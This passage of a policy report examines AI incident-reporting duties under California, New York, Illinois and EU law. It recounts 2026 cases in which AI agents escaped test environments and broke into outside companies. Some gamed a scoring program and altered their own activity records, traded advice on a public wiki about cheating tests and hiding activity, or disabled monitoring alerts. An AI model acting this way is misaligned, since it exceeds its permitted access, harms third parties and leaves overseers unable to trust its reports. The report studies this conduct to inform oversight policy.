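| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
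| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt | Exempt | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Protection for the reporter | No use limit | No use limit | No use limit | No use limit, but the Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing |

All three state laws apply to every frontier developer but penalise only large ones, those with annual revenues above $500 million. A start-up that has spent heavily on training but has little revenue must report its incidents, yet it faces no fine under these laws if it doesn't.

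The deadlines differ both in length and in when they begin. California's 15 days run from "discovering" an incident, and a developer could argue that it discovered nothing until its lawyers had decided whether the event qualified. Illinois's 72 hours begin when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so an investigator can compare the date of the report with the date of the logs. New York's text includes both starting points, joined by "or". A developer that saw the logs on Monday and reached its conclusion six weeks later might claim that the later date counts. The state would presumably reply that the earlier date sets the deadline, and a court or a regulation may have to decide.

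### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The definition that the three states share covers:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or theft or alteration of them, if this "results in death or bodily injury" to anyone;
2. any "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
3. a developer's loss of control over its model, "causing death or bodily injury";
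4. a model's use of deception against its developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring".

The deception must also occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Such deception is the only kind of incident on the list that a developer must report before any harm has occurred.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. The laws don't specify whether a catastrophic risk has "materialized" if an attack that could have killed thousands kills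 ten. The more natural reading is that the harm must reach one of the two thresholds, so the ten deaths would fall outside this part of the definition.

The reporting requirements leave large gaps. Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and destroys $900 million of other companies' data without causing bodily injury. The developer need not report it unless the agent also deceived the developer, because the damage is below $1 billion. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to California officials, the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also fell below the reporting threshold.

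The 24-hour deadline applies only when "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk. Except in cases of deception, an event counts as a critical safety incident only after it has done harm. If a developer learned that thieves had stolen its model and planned to use it in an attack the next day, these laws would not require a warning until the attack had hurt someone.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

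A separate duty covers models that a developer uses internally. Under SB 53, large developers that assess whether such use poses a catastrophic risk must send a summary of the results to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The Cal OES reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, directs developers to a portal where they can submit the summaries confidentially. New York and Illinois will require similar summaries, but developers there will need the state's agreement to use a different schedule.

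This is the closest thing in the state laws to a duty to report a dangerous capability. It can apply without any harm having occurred, even to a model that nobody outside the company has used. But it depends on the developer's own assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment. Each large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses these risks, and the state can fine it for failing to follow that framework. Running poor tests can therefore break the law, but mainly when the developer's framework promised thorough ones.

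The words "resulting from internal use" narrow the duty further. If tests show that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the main danger is that a member of the public might do so after release. While only trusted staff can use the model, the developer could reasonably conclude that internal use poses little risk and write a reassuring summary that omits the capability. The duty covers hacking ability better, because an agent working inside the company could use it against the company's own controls.

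Quarterly summaries can also come too late. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos on 24 February 2026. If it had sent a summary the day before, the next one would not have been due until late May, more than six weeks after the company announced the model.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain that California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and that public bodies then check the companies' claims. They say the state still has to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. SB 53 lets developers submit a summary without attaching the assessment, and checking will be difficult when they do. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, is more favourable. It considers compulsory transparency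 the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Four cases

The contractor rule's "credible evidence" standard sets how sure an organisation must be before it reports, not what it must report. If California replaced "discovering" a critical safety incident with having credible evidence of one, developers would still not have to report a theft of model weights that had hurt nobody. A fairer comparison is with a law requiring developers to report credible evidence of a catastrophic risk, as the states define it. The last column of the table shows what such a law would require.

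| Case | State incident reports | EU incident reports | Credible evidence of a catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private test finds a dangerous capability | No | No | Yes, unless the developer can show that the risk is not material |
| Thieves copy a model's weights but hurt nobody | No | Yes under the Code, within 5 days | Yes, if the developer knows that the model is dangerous |
| A model deceives its developer during ordinary work | Only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No, unless serious harm follows | Only if the model could also contribute to a catastrophe |
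| A customer suffers an injury after taking a model's advice | No | Yes, if the injury is serious | No |

#### A private test

Suppose a developer gives an unreleased model to volunteers with little training in biology, and they complete several steps towards making a dangerous virus. A comparison group without the model can't complete those steps. Nobody has fallen ill and the model hasn't deceived anyone, so the result is neither a critical safety incident nor a serious incident.

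A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a model. Providers that have signed the EU Code also send the AI Office a report on the model's risks around the time of release. A developer that shelves a model or uses it only internally does not have to publish the summary or send the report.

Under the credible-evidence trigger, the developer would check the test for obvious flaws, such as giving one group an easier task, and then report. The developer might still argue that a model on a secure server poses no material risk. A trigger that specified the capability itself would prevent that argument. Chemical companies can't make a similar argument because their reporting duty covers substances still in research.

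#### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so officials would want to know about the theft immediately. The state laws require a report only when the theft leads to death or bodily injury. By then, the report is much less useful as a warning, and the developer may never learn that a stolen copy was involved.

The EU Code does better by directing signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, explicitly including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. A provider that hasn't signed could argue that the Act's own definition doesn't cover a theft that hasn't yet harmed people, property, infrastructure or anyone's rights.

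Under a credible-evidence rule, an alert about an unusually large data transfer would be a reason to investigate, and logs showing that the weights had left the network would be credible evidence of theft. Whether the theft created a catastrophic risk would depend on what the model could do. A developer that had tested the model and found it dangerous would have to report, but one that had never tested it could say it had no evidence of such a risk. Unless the law also required the tests, the rule would give developers a reason not to run them.

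#### Deception during ordinary work

Suppose a coding agent is repairing a program that keeps crashing. It switches off the system that logs its network connections, finishes the repair and tells its supervisor that the logging is still on. The agent has deceived its developer and disabled monitoring, and no one had set up a test to provoke this.

The remaining question is whether the episode shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer could say that the agent was taking a shortcut and is no more able to cause a disaster than it was the week before. An official might answer that a model that will block its own monitoring is more dangerous, whatever the reason. Both positions are reasonable, and under these laws the developer judges first. If it decides not to report, the state may never learn of the episode.

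The event would fall outside the definition if the agent had deceived a customer instead of its developer, or if it had deceived its developer in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Developers are most likely to see the behaviour in these tests. The exemption for tests has a sensible purpose, because developers might run fewer of them if they had to report every one that provoked the behaviour. But it also keeps the state from seeing results that might have warned it about the coding agent.

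The EU rules require no report, since nothing on the Act's list of harms has occurred. Under the credible-evidence trigger, the developer would not have to decide whether the risk had increased. If earlier tests had shown that the agent could break into well-defended networks, those results and the records of its deception would probably be enough together to require a report. The same records would not be enough for a weaker model.

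#### An injured customer

If a man follows a chatbot's mistaken advice about combining two medicines and spends a week in hospital, no state law requires the developer to report it, because the developer hasn't lost control of the model and one injury is far short of a catastrophe. In the EU, the provider must report serious harm to health if its model directly or indirectly led to it. Under the Code, the provider has 15 days to report, or 10 if the person dies.

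In the United States, developers must report some lesser injuries. The laws cover loss of control that causes bodily injury, but they don't define loss of control or require the injury to be serious. If a laboratory robot running on a frontier model ignored a command to stop and bruised a technician, the developer might well have to report it.

The credible-evidence trigger would not cover the patient either. A trigger aimed at catastrophes will miss ordinary harm no matter how little certainty it requires, so a legislature that wants information about both needs two triggers.

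### What silence costs and what a report costs

The state penalties are small compared with the revenues of the companies that face them. For a developer with revenues of $10 billion a year and a 20% chance of being caught if it hides an incident, California's largest fine adds $200,000 to the expected cost of hiding it. The EU's largest fine, 3% of turnover, would be $300 million, which adds $60 million. If the developer fears that a report would delay a launch and cost it one day's revenue, about $27 million, California's fine alone would not be enough to make it report, but the EU's could be. These figures assume the maximum fine for a single violation, which regulators rarely impose. The embarrassment of getting caught may well matter more to the company than any fine in California.

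The exemptions from public-records law don't prevent officials from using a report against the developer. In Illinois each report goes straight to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for penalties. New York's office must consider passing reports to its attorney general. A drafting error may also weaken New York's exemption, which covers internal-use assessments made "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", although the duty to submit them is in the next section, the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026).

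A state report must also explain why the incident qualifies. A developer may in effect have to admit that it lost control of its model and that someone was hurt, and an injured person's lawyer would want that admission as evidence. Contractors reporting to the General Services Administration often called their problems overpayments, apparently to avoid a similar admission. New York's law lets a large developer argue later that someone else was responsible for the harm.

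The Commission's statement that reporting is no admission of wrongdoing may reassure a firm whose main worry is how a report will look. But it protects the firm much less than a limit on how regulators can use the report would. The AI Office can use the facts in a report to ask further questions, and may fine the firm based on the answers.

LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws require reports without saying what investigation should follow or what evidence the developer must keep. A developer could send a brief, accurate statement and let the logs expire. The EU Code goes further, telling signatories to provide a root cause analysis, send updates while an incident remains unresolved, and keep incident records for at least five years. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU doesn't require an independent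 outside investigation.

New York could fill part of the gap without another statute. Its office can make rules, and the Act allows it to consider extra reporting requirements, including information about what happens after an incident. Its power to require reports of capabilities is less certain, since a developer might object that the legislature chose to cover only incidents. The office was still setting itself up in late 2026. It opened a portal on 10 November for large developers to register, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

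The public will learn little for some time. From January 2027, California must produce annual reports with anonymised totals. New York must do the same from 2028 and Illinois from 2029.

### Protection for employees who report

An employee can sometimes report more than the employer has to. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act. The biologist who ran the private test in the earlier case could report the result even though the company does not have to. She would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger was specific and substantial, which is harder to show while the model is on a secure server.

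If a company dismisses an employee and she shows that her report contributed to the decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the employee monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. That makes it harder for senior managers to say later that they hadn't discovered a problem.

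The protection covers only the few employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who works on billing and finds the virus results in a shared folder would not be covered. California's general whistleblower law would protect him if he reported a violation, but the company may not have broken any law by keeping the results to itself. Outside evaluators may know as much about the model as the biologist does, but they aren't covered because they aren't employees.

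The engineer would be better protected in Illinois. The state's AI law protects the same narrow group as California's, but its general Whistleblower Act covers any employee who tells a government agency, in good faith, about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. SB 315 adds violations of the AI law to that Act. SB 315 contains an error too, because its clause keeping whistleblowers' reports out of public records cites the wrong section.

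New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, but the state's general labour law protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting a substantial and specific danger to the public. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, may therefore give a billing engineer the weakest protection.

The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it also protects contractors and former staff. It protects people who report actual or likely breaches, but not those who report hazards alone. However, Article 55 of the Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so someone who saw a company ignore a dangerous test result could often describe that as a breach.

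None of the three state laws offers an informant a reward.

### Federal rules and the risk of pre-emption

Congress has not passed an equivalent law. In October 2026 a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a disclosure process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. Companies that want the government's goodwill have a political reason to follow the task force's statement, but the statement doesn't by itself create a penalty for failing to disclose.

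The federal government has also actively opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. Dunne's article for the GW Regulatory Studies Center describes an executive order of December 2025 that threatens to withhold federal funding from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy. The order cannot repeal state laws. Colorado, Utah and Texas narrowed or withdrew legislation, but California, New York and Illinois went ahead.

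An Act of Congress could override state AI laws, and SB 53 gives way to federal law by its own terms. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in Congress released a draft bill that would make the three states' approach federal. If the bill kept the states' definition of a critical safety incident, the federal duty to report would usually begin after someone has been hurt.

The states have also planned for federal rules that don't displace their own. Under each law, officials can designate federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's, and developers can then comply by following those. New York would still require a copy of every report when it is sent to federal authorities, and Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if it also required independent audits. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether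 they follow their own safety frameworks. Those frameworks must explain how the company identifies critical safety incidents, so the auditor may be the first outsider with a legal right to ask how thoroughly the company looks for them.

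## What came out about the AI agent incidents of 2026, and how

In mid-2026, AI agents built by at least four developers entered computer systems without permission. California's reporting law and Article 55 of the EU AI Act already applied, but the public learned of the incidents in other ways. The table lists the main cases in the order they became public.

| What happened | When the developer knew | How the public learned | Did a law require a report? |
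|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, mainly on 11–13 July | 20 July, by OpenAI's account | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI named its agents on 21 July | California's emergency office thought not; unclear in the EU |
| An unreleased OpenAI model left its test environment and posted on the software site GitHub | By 20 July | OpenAI, 20 July | Probably not |
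| Anthropic's models entered outside systems in four incidents | Unclear | Anthropic, 30 July to 9 September | Not in California |
| A Meta model entered another company's systems | Unclear | Meta confirmed it in August | Not in California |
| OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board from May | Weeks before 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters, 4 September; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Not in the US; possibly in the EU |
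| A Google model entered three companies' systems | Unclear | Google confirmed it in September | Probably not in California |
| Agents at work inside OpenAI suppressed monitoring alerts | Unclear | OpenAI, early October | Possibly in California |

These are only the publicised cases, so they can't show how common such incidents are. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that a model had escaped containment. It warned that silence from Meta, Google DeepMind and others didn't mean they had nothing to disclose. By September, Meta and Google had both confirmed incidents.

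### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

In July OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could hack. The company had switched off the safeguards it uses in public versions and ran the models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

On 26 August, OpenAI published its own investigation, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a review that OpenAI had requested. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises both. About 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them went on to join the attack. METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce answers to the test, and attacked Hugging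 Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could get it to accept those answers as genuine. The agents also put a lot of effort into altering the records of their actions.

By OpenAI's account, the core of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's internal monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its agents were the attackers. It disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

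The case for disclosure duties assumes first that the firm looks for the problem and finds it, and this incident bears mainly on that assumption. Once OpenAI had the evidence, it went public faster than any of the AI laws would normally have required. The damaging delay was the week before it had the evidence, which a deadline that runs from discovery can't shorten. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Mission Local reports that the company had acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May.

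Some facts also reached officials even though no law required anyone to report them. In July, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED. What the authorities received, and when, is not public.

### Did California's law cover the attack?

The attack didn't kill or injure anyone and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it doesn't fit three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in California's law, SB 53. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Arnold and Llerena applied these criteria in July, before the detailed reports came out, and concluded that the attack arguably fell outside the law.

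They were unsure whether the agents' conduct counted as deception. The agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which could count, but they might equally have used every means available without trying to hide anything. The public facts in July didn't settle the question. The August reports make deception much easier to argue, because the agents altered records of their own activity. OpenAI could still reply that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program rather than the developer. That reply seems weak, because falsifying scores and activity records deceives the developers who rely on them to learn what their models are doing.

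KQED reported that the law expressly exempts the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exemption more narrowly, and the wording supports them, because it covers only a test designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. OpenAI had set out to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, and nothing suggests that it planned for an attack on a real company.

Catastrophic risk is the hardest element to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena accept that better autonomous hacking makes an agent's actions potentially more consequential, but point out that most improvements in AI models do the same. They consider an attack with limited financial harm and no injuries far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the statute. However, the law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions models that evade control and models that carry out cyberattacks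 without meaningful human supervision, and hundreds of agents had just done both. An official who relied on that argument would still have to explain how the same conduct could lead to a catastrophe on the scale the statute requires.

A company had to report only if every element of the duty was met. Suppose its lawyer thinks there is an 80% chance that the agents' conduct was deception, an 80% chance that the exemption doesn't apply, and a 30% chance that the risk was high enough. If the three are independent, the chance that the company had to report is about 19%.

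The state agreed that no report was due. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold". His office receives the reports, so its view matters in practice, but no court has ruled on the question. Snow spoke 16 days before the reports that described the altered records. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its 15-day deadline was 4 August, three weeks before the public had the best evidence of deception. Arnold and Llerena object that the law shouldn't demand the information needed to judge an event before a report is due, because the report should produce that information.

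The second premise, that the finding meets the trigger, was therefore false under the state's interpretation of SB 53. A spokesperson for Snow's office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024.

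An episode that drew much less attention may fit the fourth category better. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported early in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. If those agents were doing ordinary work, the exemption for tests wouldn't apply, and disabling a monitor comes close to what the law describes. The company would still have had to decide whether the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Reports to the state are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it filed one.

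### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents had also been active since May on DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language site about programming that anyone can edit. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They found more than 15,000 edits there in which agents had swapped advice on cheating in tests, getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding what they were doing. When the site's moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents made backups.

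Seetharaman and Satter broke the story for Reuters on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The evidence linking the agents to OpenAI was circumstantial but strong. About half of the agents used names that suggested the company, much of the traffic came from a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly. OpenAI said that day that it couldn't respond properly because Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it their report, but it confirmed the episode the next day.

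Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. The company has not said when it found out. According to the researchers' report, described in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), the agents' activity lasted about two months and stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site. If those visitors shut the agents down, the company knew by about July.

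This case bears most directly on the third premise, that reporting harms the firm less than silence. OpenAI was already dealing with the fallout from the Hugging Face incident, and admitting to a second one would have made it worse. It also had some reason to think the wiki edits might go unnoticed, since hardly anyone used the site. But the edits were public, and two outsiders found them within weeks of the Hugging Face disclosures.

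OpenAI gave a more innocent explanation. It said it regarded the wiki as a case of misalignment, meaning an AI system had failed to follow human intentions, and that it had already disclosed similar cases. It added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting them. Hospitals gave a similar explanation for much of the harm they missed. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company decided to hide an incident or never thought it needed a separate announcement.

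#### The dispute over a wider inquiry

Some of OpenAI's investigators wanted to look more closely at the pattern the wiki was part of. Four people told Reuters that others at the company, including legal advisers, resisted efforts to widen the inquiry. A spokesperson said claims that the legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident were false. The spokesperson also said the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and wouldn't have belonged in a report on that attack.

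The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to. The four people described resistance to a broader inquiry, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation of "the incident". A lawyer could support a thorough inquiry into one attack and still oppose extending it to others. Nolan goes further than the Reuters story, writing that employees had described pressure from executives to keep quiet. The sources are anonymous and neither side has published documents, so the question remains open.

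If the four people are right, critics of disclosure duties have an example of lawyers narrowing a search, but only weak evidence that a reporting duty caused it. No US law required OpenAI to report the wiki, and by early August the company faced demands from state attorneys general, which would give any lawyer a reason to be cautious. The EU's duty did apply to OpenAI in general, so it could have played some part.

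#### A promised framework

In its statement of 5 September, which Satter reported for Reuters, OpenAI said that its "misalignment disclosure practices need to expand for this new phase of model capabilities". It promised to publish a framework within weeks for reporting incidents during training, testing and deployment.

It is unclear whether the framework ever appeared. In mid-November an OpenAI spokesperson gave Boone a list of the company's responses to the Hugging Face attack, which included a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. That sounds like a way to detect incidents rather than a commitment to disclose them, which would need to specify which incidents OpenAI will reveal, to whom and how quickly.

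#### The report to Brussels

On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters for judging whether self-disclosure duties led to early disclosure in this case. If the report arrived in July or August, a legal duty, or at least the existence of an official channel, would have got the facts to an authority while the public knew nothing. If it arrived after 4 September, it would have told the Commission little that it couldn't read in the news.

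It is also uncertain whether the Act required the report. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives two reasons for doubt. First, the EU Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting cybersecurity breaches and serious harm, but the agents stole nothing from the wiki and nobody has shown measurable damage. Second, Article 55 applies to models that a provider has placed on the market, and neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said whether the agents on the wiki ran on one. The second reason also applies to the Hugging Face incident, because the model chiefly responsible was internal. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on the market, also took part, so OpenAI could not rely solely on the argument that the main model was internal.

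OpenAI may therefore have filed a report that it wasn't strictly required to file, as some US contractors do in close cases. It had reason to be cautious, because the Commission had gained the power to fine providers only a month earlier.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take. He added that the Commission was still in close contact with OpenAI. The Commission had not announced any enforcement step at that point.

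Members of the US Congress got less information. After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the first version of the state's AI safety law, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, and whether this showed the need for compulsory rules. The contrast supports the case for such rules only if OpenAI told the EU before the story broke.

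### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic described its four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). They happened during cybersecurity tests in which the company had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation. A configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. British government testers separately reported another incident.

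That finding about concealment puts the incidents outside SB 53, because only the law's fourth category could have applied and it requires deception. A model that breaks into any number of outside companies doesn't meet the definition if it acts openly and leaves accurate records. Mission Local confirms that the law covered neither Anthropic's incidents nor Meta's.

Less is known about the other two companies' incidents. CNN reported Meta's in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*).

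Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face, and Meta's and Google's followed. One plausible reason is that OpenAI's case led the others to search their own records. It may also have made admitting a break-in easier, since the second company to report one attracts less attention than the first, and a company that stays silent while its rivals confess looks worse if someone finds out later. This would be a mild version of what happens among cartel members, although no developer was competing for immunity. The order of events fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. The incidents are relevant to both the first and third premises, because these developers found a problem and disclosed it even though no US law required them to. It is unclear how long each of them had known before disclosing.

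### What the outside investigators agreed not to examine

The fourth premise is that the facts reach the authority and the firm withholds nothing that matters. Much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face incident comes from METR and Redwood's review, so the review's limits are important.

OpenAI chose the terms of the review, which two researchers from METR and one from Redwood carried out over a few days at the company's San Francisco offices. Forlini reports that they were to examine events from 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. The two reports may differ only in emphasis, because METR said the roughly 1,300 agent transcripts it received focused on the shorter period. Either way, the review left out the activity that began in May. It also excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July.

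The investigators also agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and repaired the problem. They could describe in detail what the agents did, but could not judge whether the company had responded properly to what it knew. An authority enforcing a disclosure duty would need to answer those questions.

Critics thought this made a truly independent inquiry impossible. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the inquiry to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage, with a few days to read thousands of pages of logs. David Krueger, who studies AI at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on developers for future access, so they have to consider how hard they can push. METR was more positive. It thanked OpenAI for the transcripts, which included the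 agents' step-by-step reasoning, and called this an excellent precedent for independent investigations.

Both assessments are reasonable. The review was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own report, and it revealed the altered records and the agents' real reason for attacking Hugging Face. The brief reports that state laws require would have contained nothing comparable. But OpenAI could have refused the review, and a company can leave a question out of a review's terms if it expects an embarrassing answer. OpenAI's report also omitted the instructions the company had given the agents, which would help outsiders judge how far the test encouraged the attack.

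### From disclosure to a lawsuit

On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI named its agents, the Iowa Attorney General announced a letter to the company from 15 state attorneys general in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The coalition told OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until it could meet the states' conditions, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

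The states also told OpenAI to preserve all records relating "in any way to the July 2026 intrusion of Hugging Face", according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The demand is broad, but it may not cover the wiki episode, which OpenAI says was unrelated. The coalition had no public sign of that episode in early August. Officials who learn about incidents from a company's announcements will tend to ask only about the incidents it has announced.

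Alabama went further on 21 August, when its Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer-protection laws. OpenAI replied that it would share a technical report with the relevant authorities and publish its findings. It published the findings five days later.

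California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta accuses OpenAI of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about its safety practices. He wants the court to order changes to those practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants.

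The state with the first AI incident-reporting law is therefore using older, general laws to pursue the most famous AI incident. The penalties could be small. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, though the court might count violations differently. Court orders over how OpenAI trains and tests its models could cost the company far more.

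#### What the complaint relies on

The case rests partly on what OpenAI published or told the state. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta repeats OpenAI's claim that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, and he treats this as evidence of alarming gaps in monitoring. Boone reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October admission about suppressed alerts and a November research report in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. The accusation of deception depends on OpenAI's earlier public assurances that it tested its models securely and watched them constantly.

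Other details in the complaint appear to come from outsiders. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, reports about 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack, the same figures as METR and Redwood. Its figure of roughly 17,600 hostile actions is close to the "more than 17,000" that Hugging Face announced on 16 July. Bonta also alleges attacks that had received little attention, including intrusions into foreign government databases holding health information.

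During the state's investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Bonta says the company had made only 27 of those incidents public. If he is right, about two-thirds stayed hidden from the public until a state with legal powers asked. Neither side has published a list, so some of the incidents may have been trivial, and the total includes only the losses of control that OpenAI noticed. Even so, these figures are the closest available equivalent to the hospital studies of unreported harm.

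The subpoena produced a count but few details. Bonta accuses OpenAI of thwarting his investigation by supplying little more than public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. This again concerns the fourth premise, because if he is right, a company that resists can keep an authority from getting the facts it needs, even when a court backs the demand. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to. It also says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

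Bonta sued four months after the attack, when OpenAI had already changed its test environments and monitoring. The fifth premise requires an authority to act in time, and by that standard the suit was slow. But investigations of this kind usually take months, and the coalition's letter in August had asked for an immediate halt to the tests.

The lawsuit could also affect what other developers disclose. In terms of the earlier model, it makes reporting riskier for a developer, because OpenAI's published findings and its answer to investigators now appear in a case against it. But OpenAI could not have avoided scrutiny by staying silent about the attack on Hugging Face. The victim had already published an account of it, and Bonta objects to what the company withheld as well as to what it did. The lawsuit's effect on disclosure is more worrying for incidents that no victim notices. A developer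 whose agent has escaped without doing visible damage might look at the 53 incidents that OpenAI had kept private and conclude that OpenAI's mistake was telling the state how many there were.

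## Which features of a duty would bring out AI failures earlier

California's lawsuit may lead developers to keep quiet about incidents nobody else has noticed. Six changes to a reporting duty could make staying silent less attractive or harder to sustain. Nobody has tested these changes on AI developers, so the case for each rests on evidence from other industries and reasoning about incentives.

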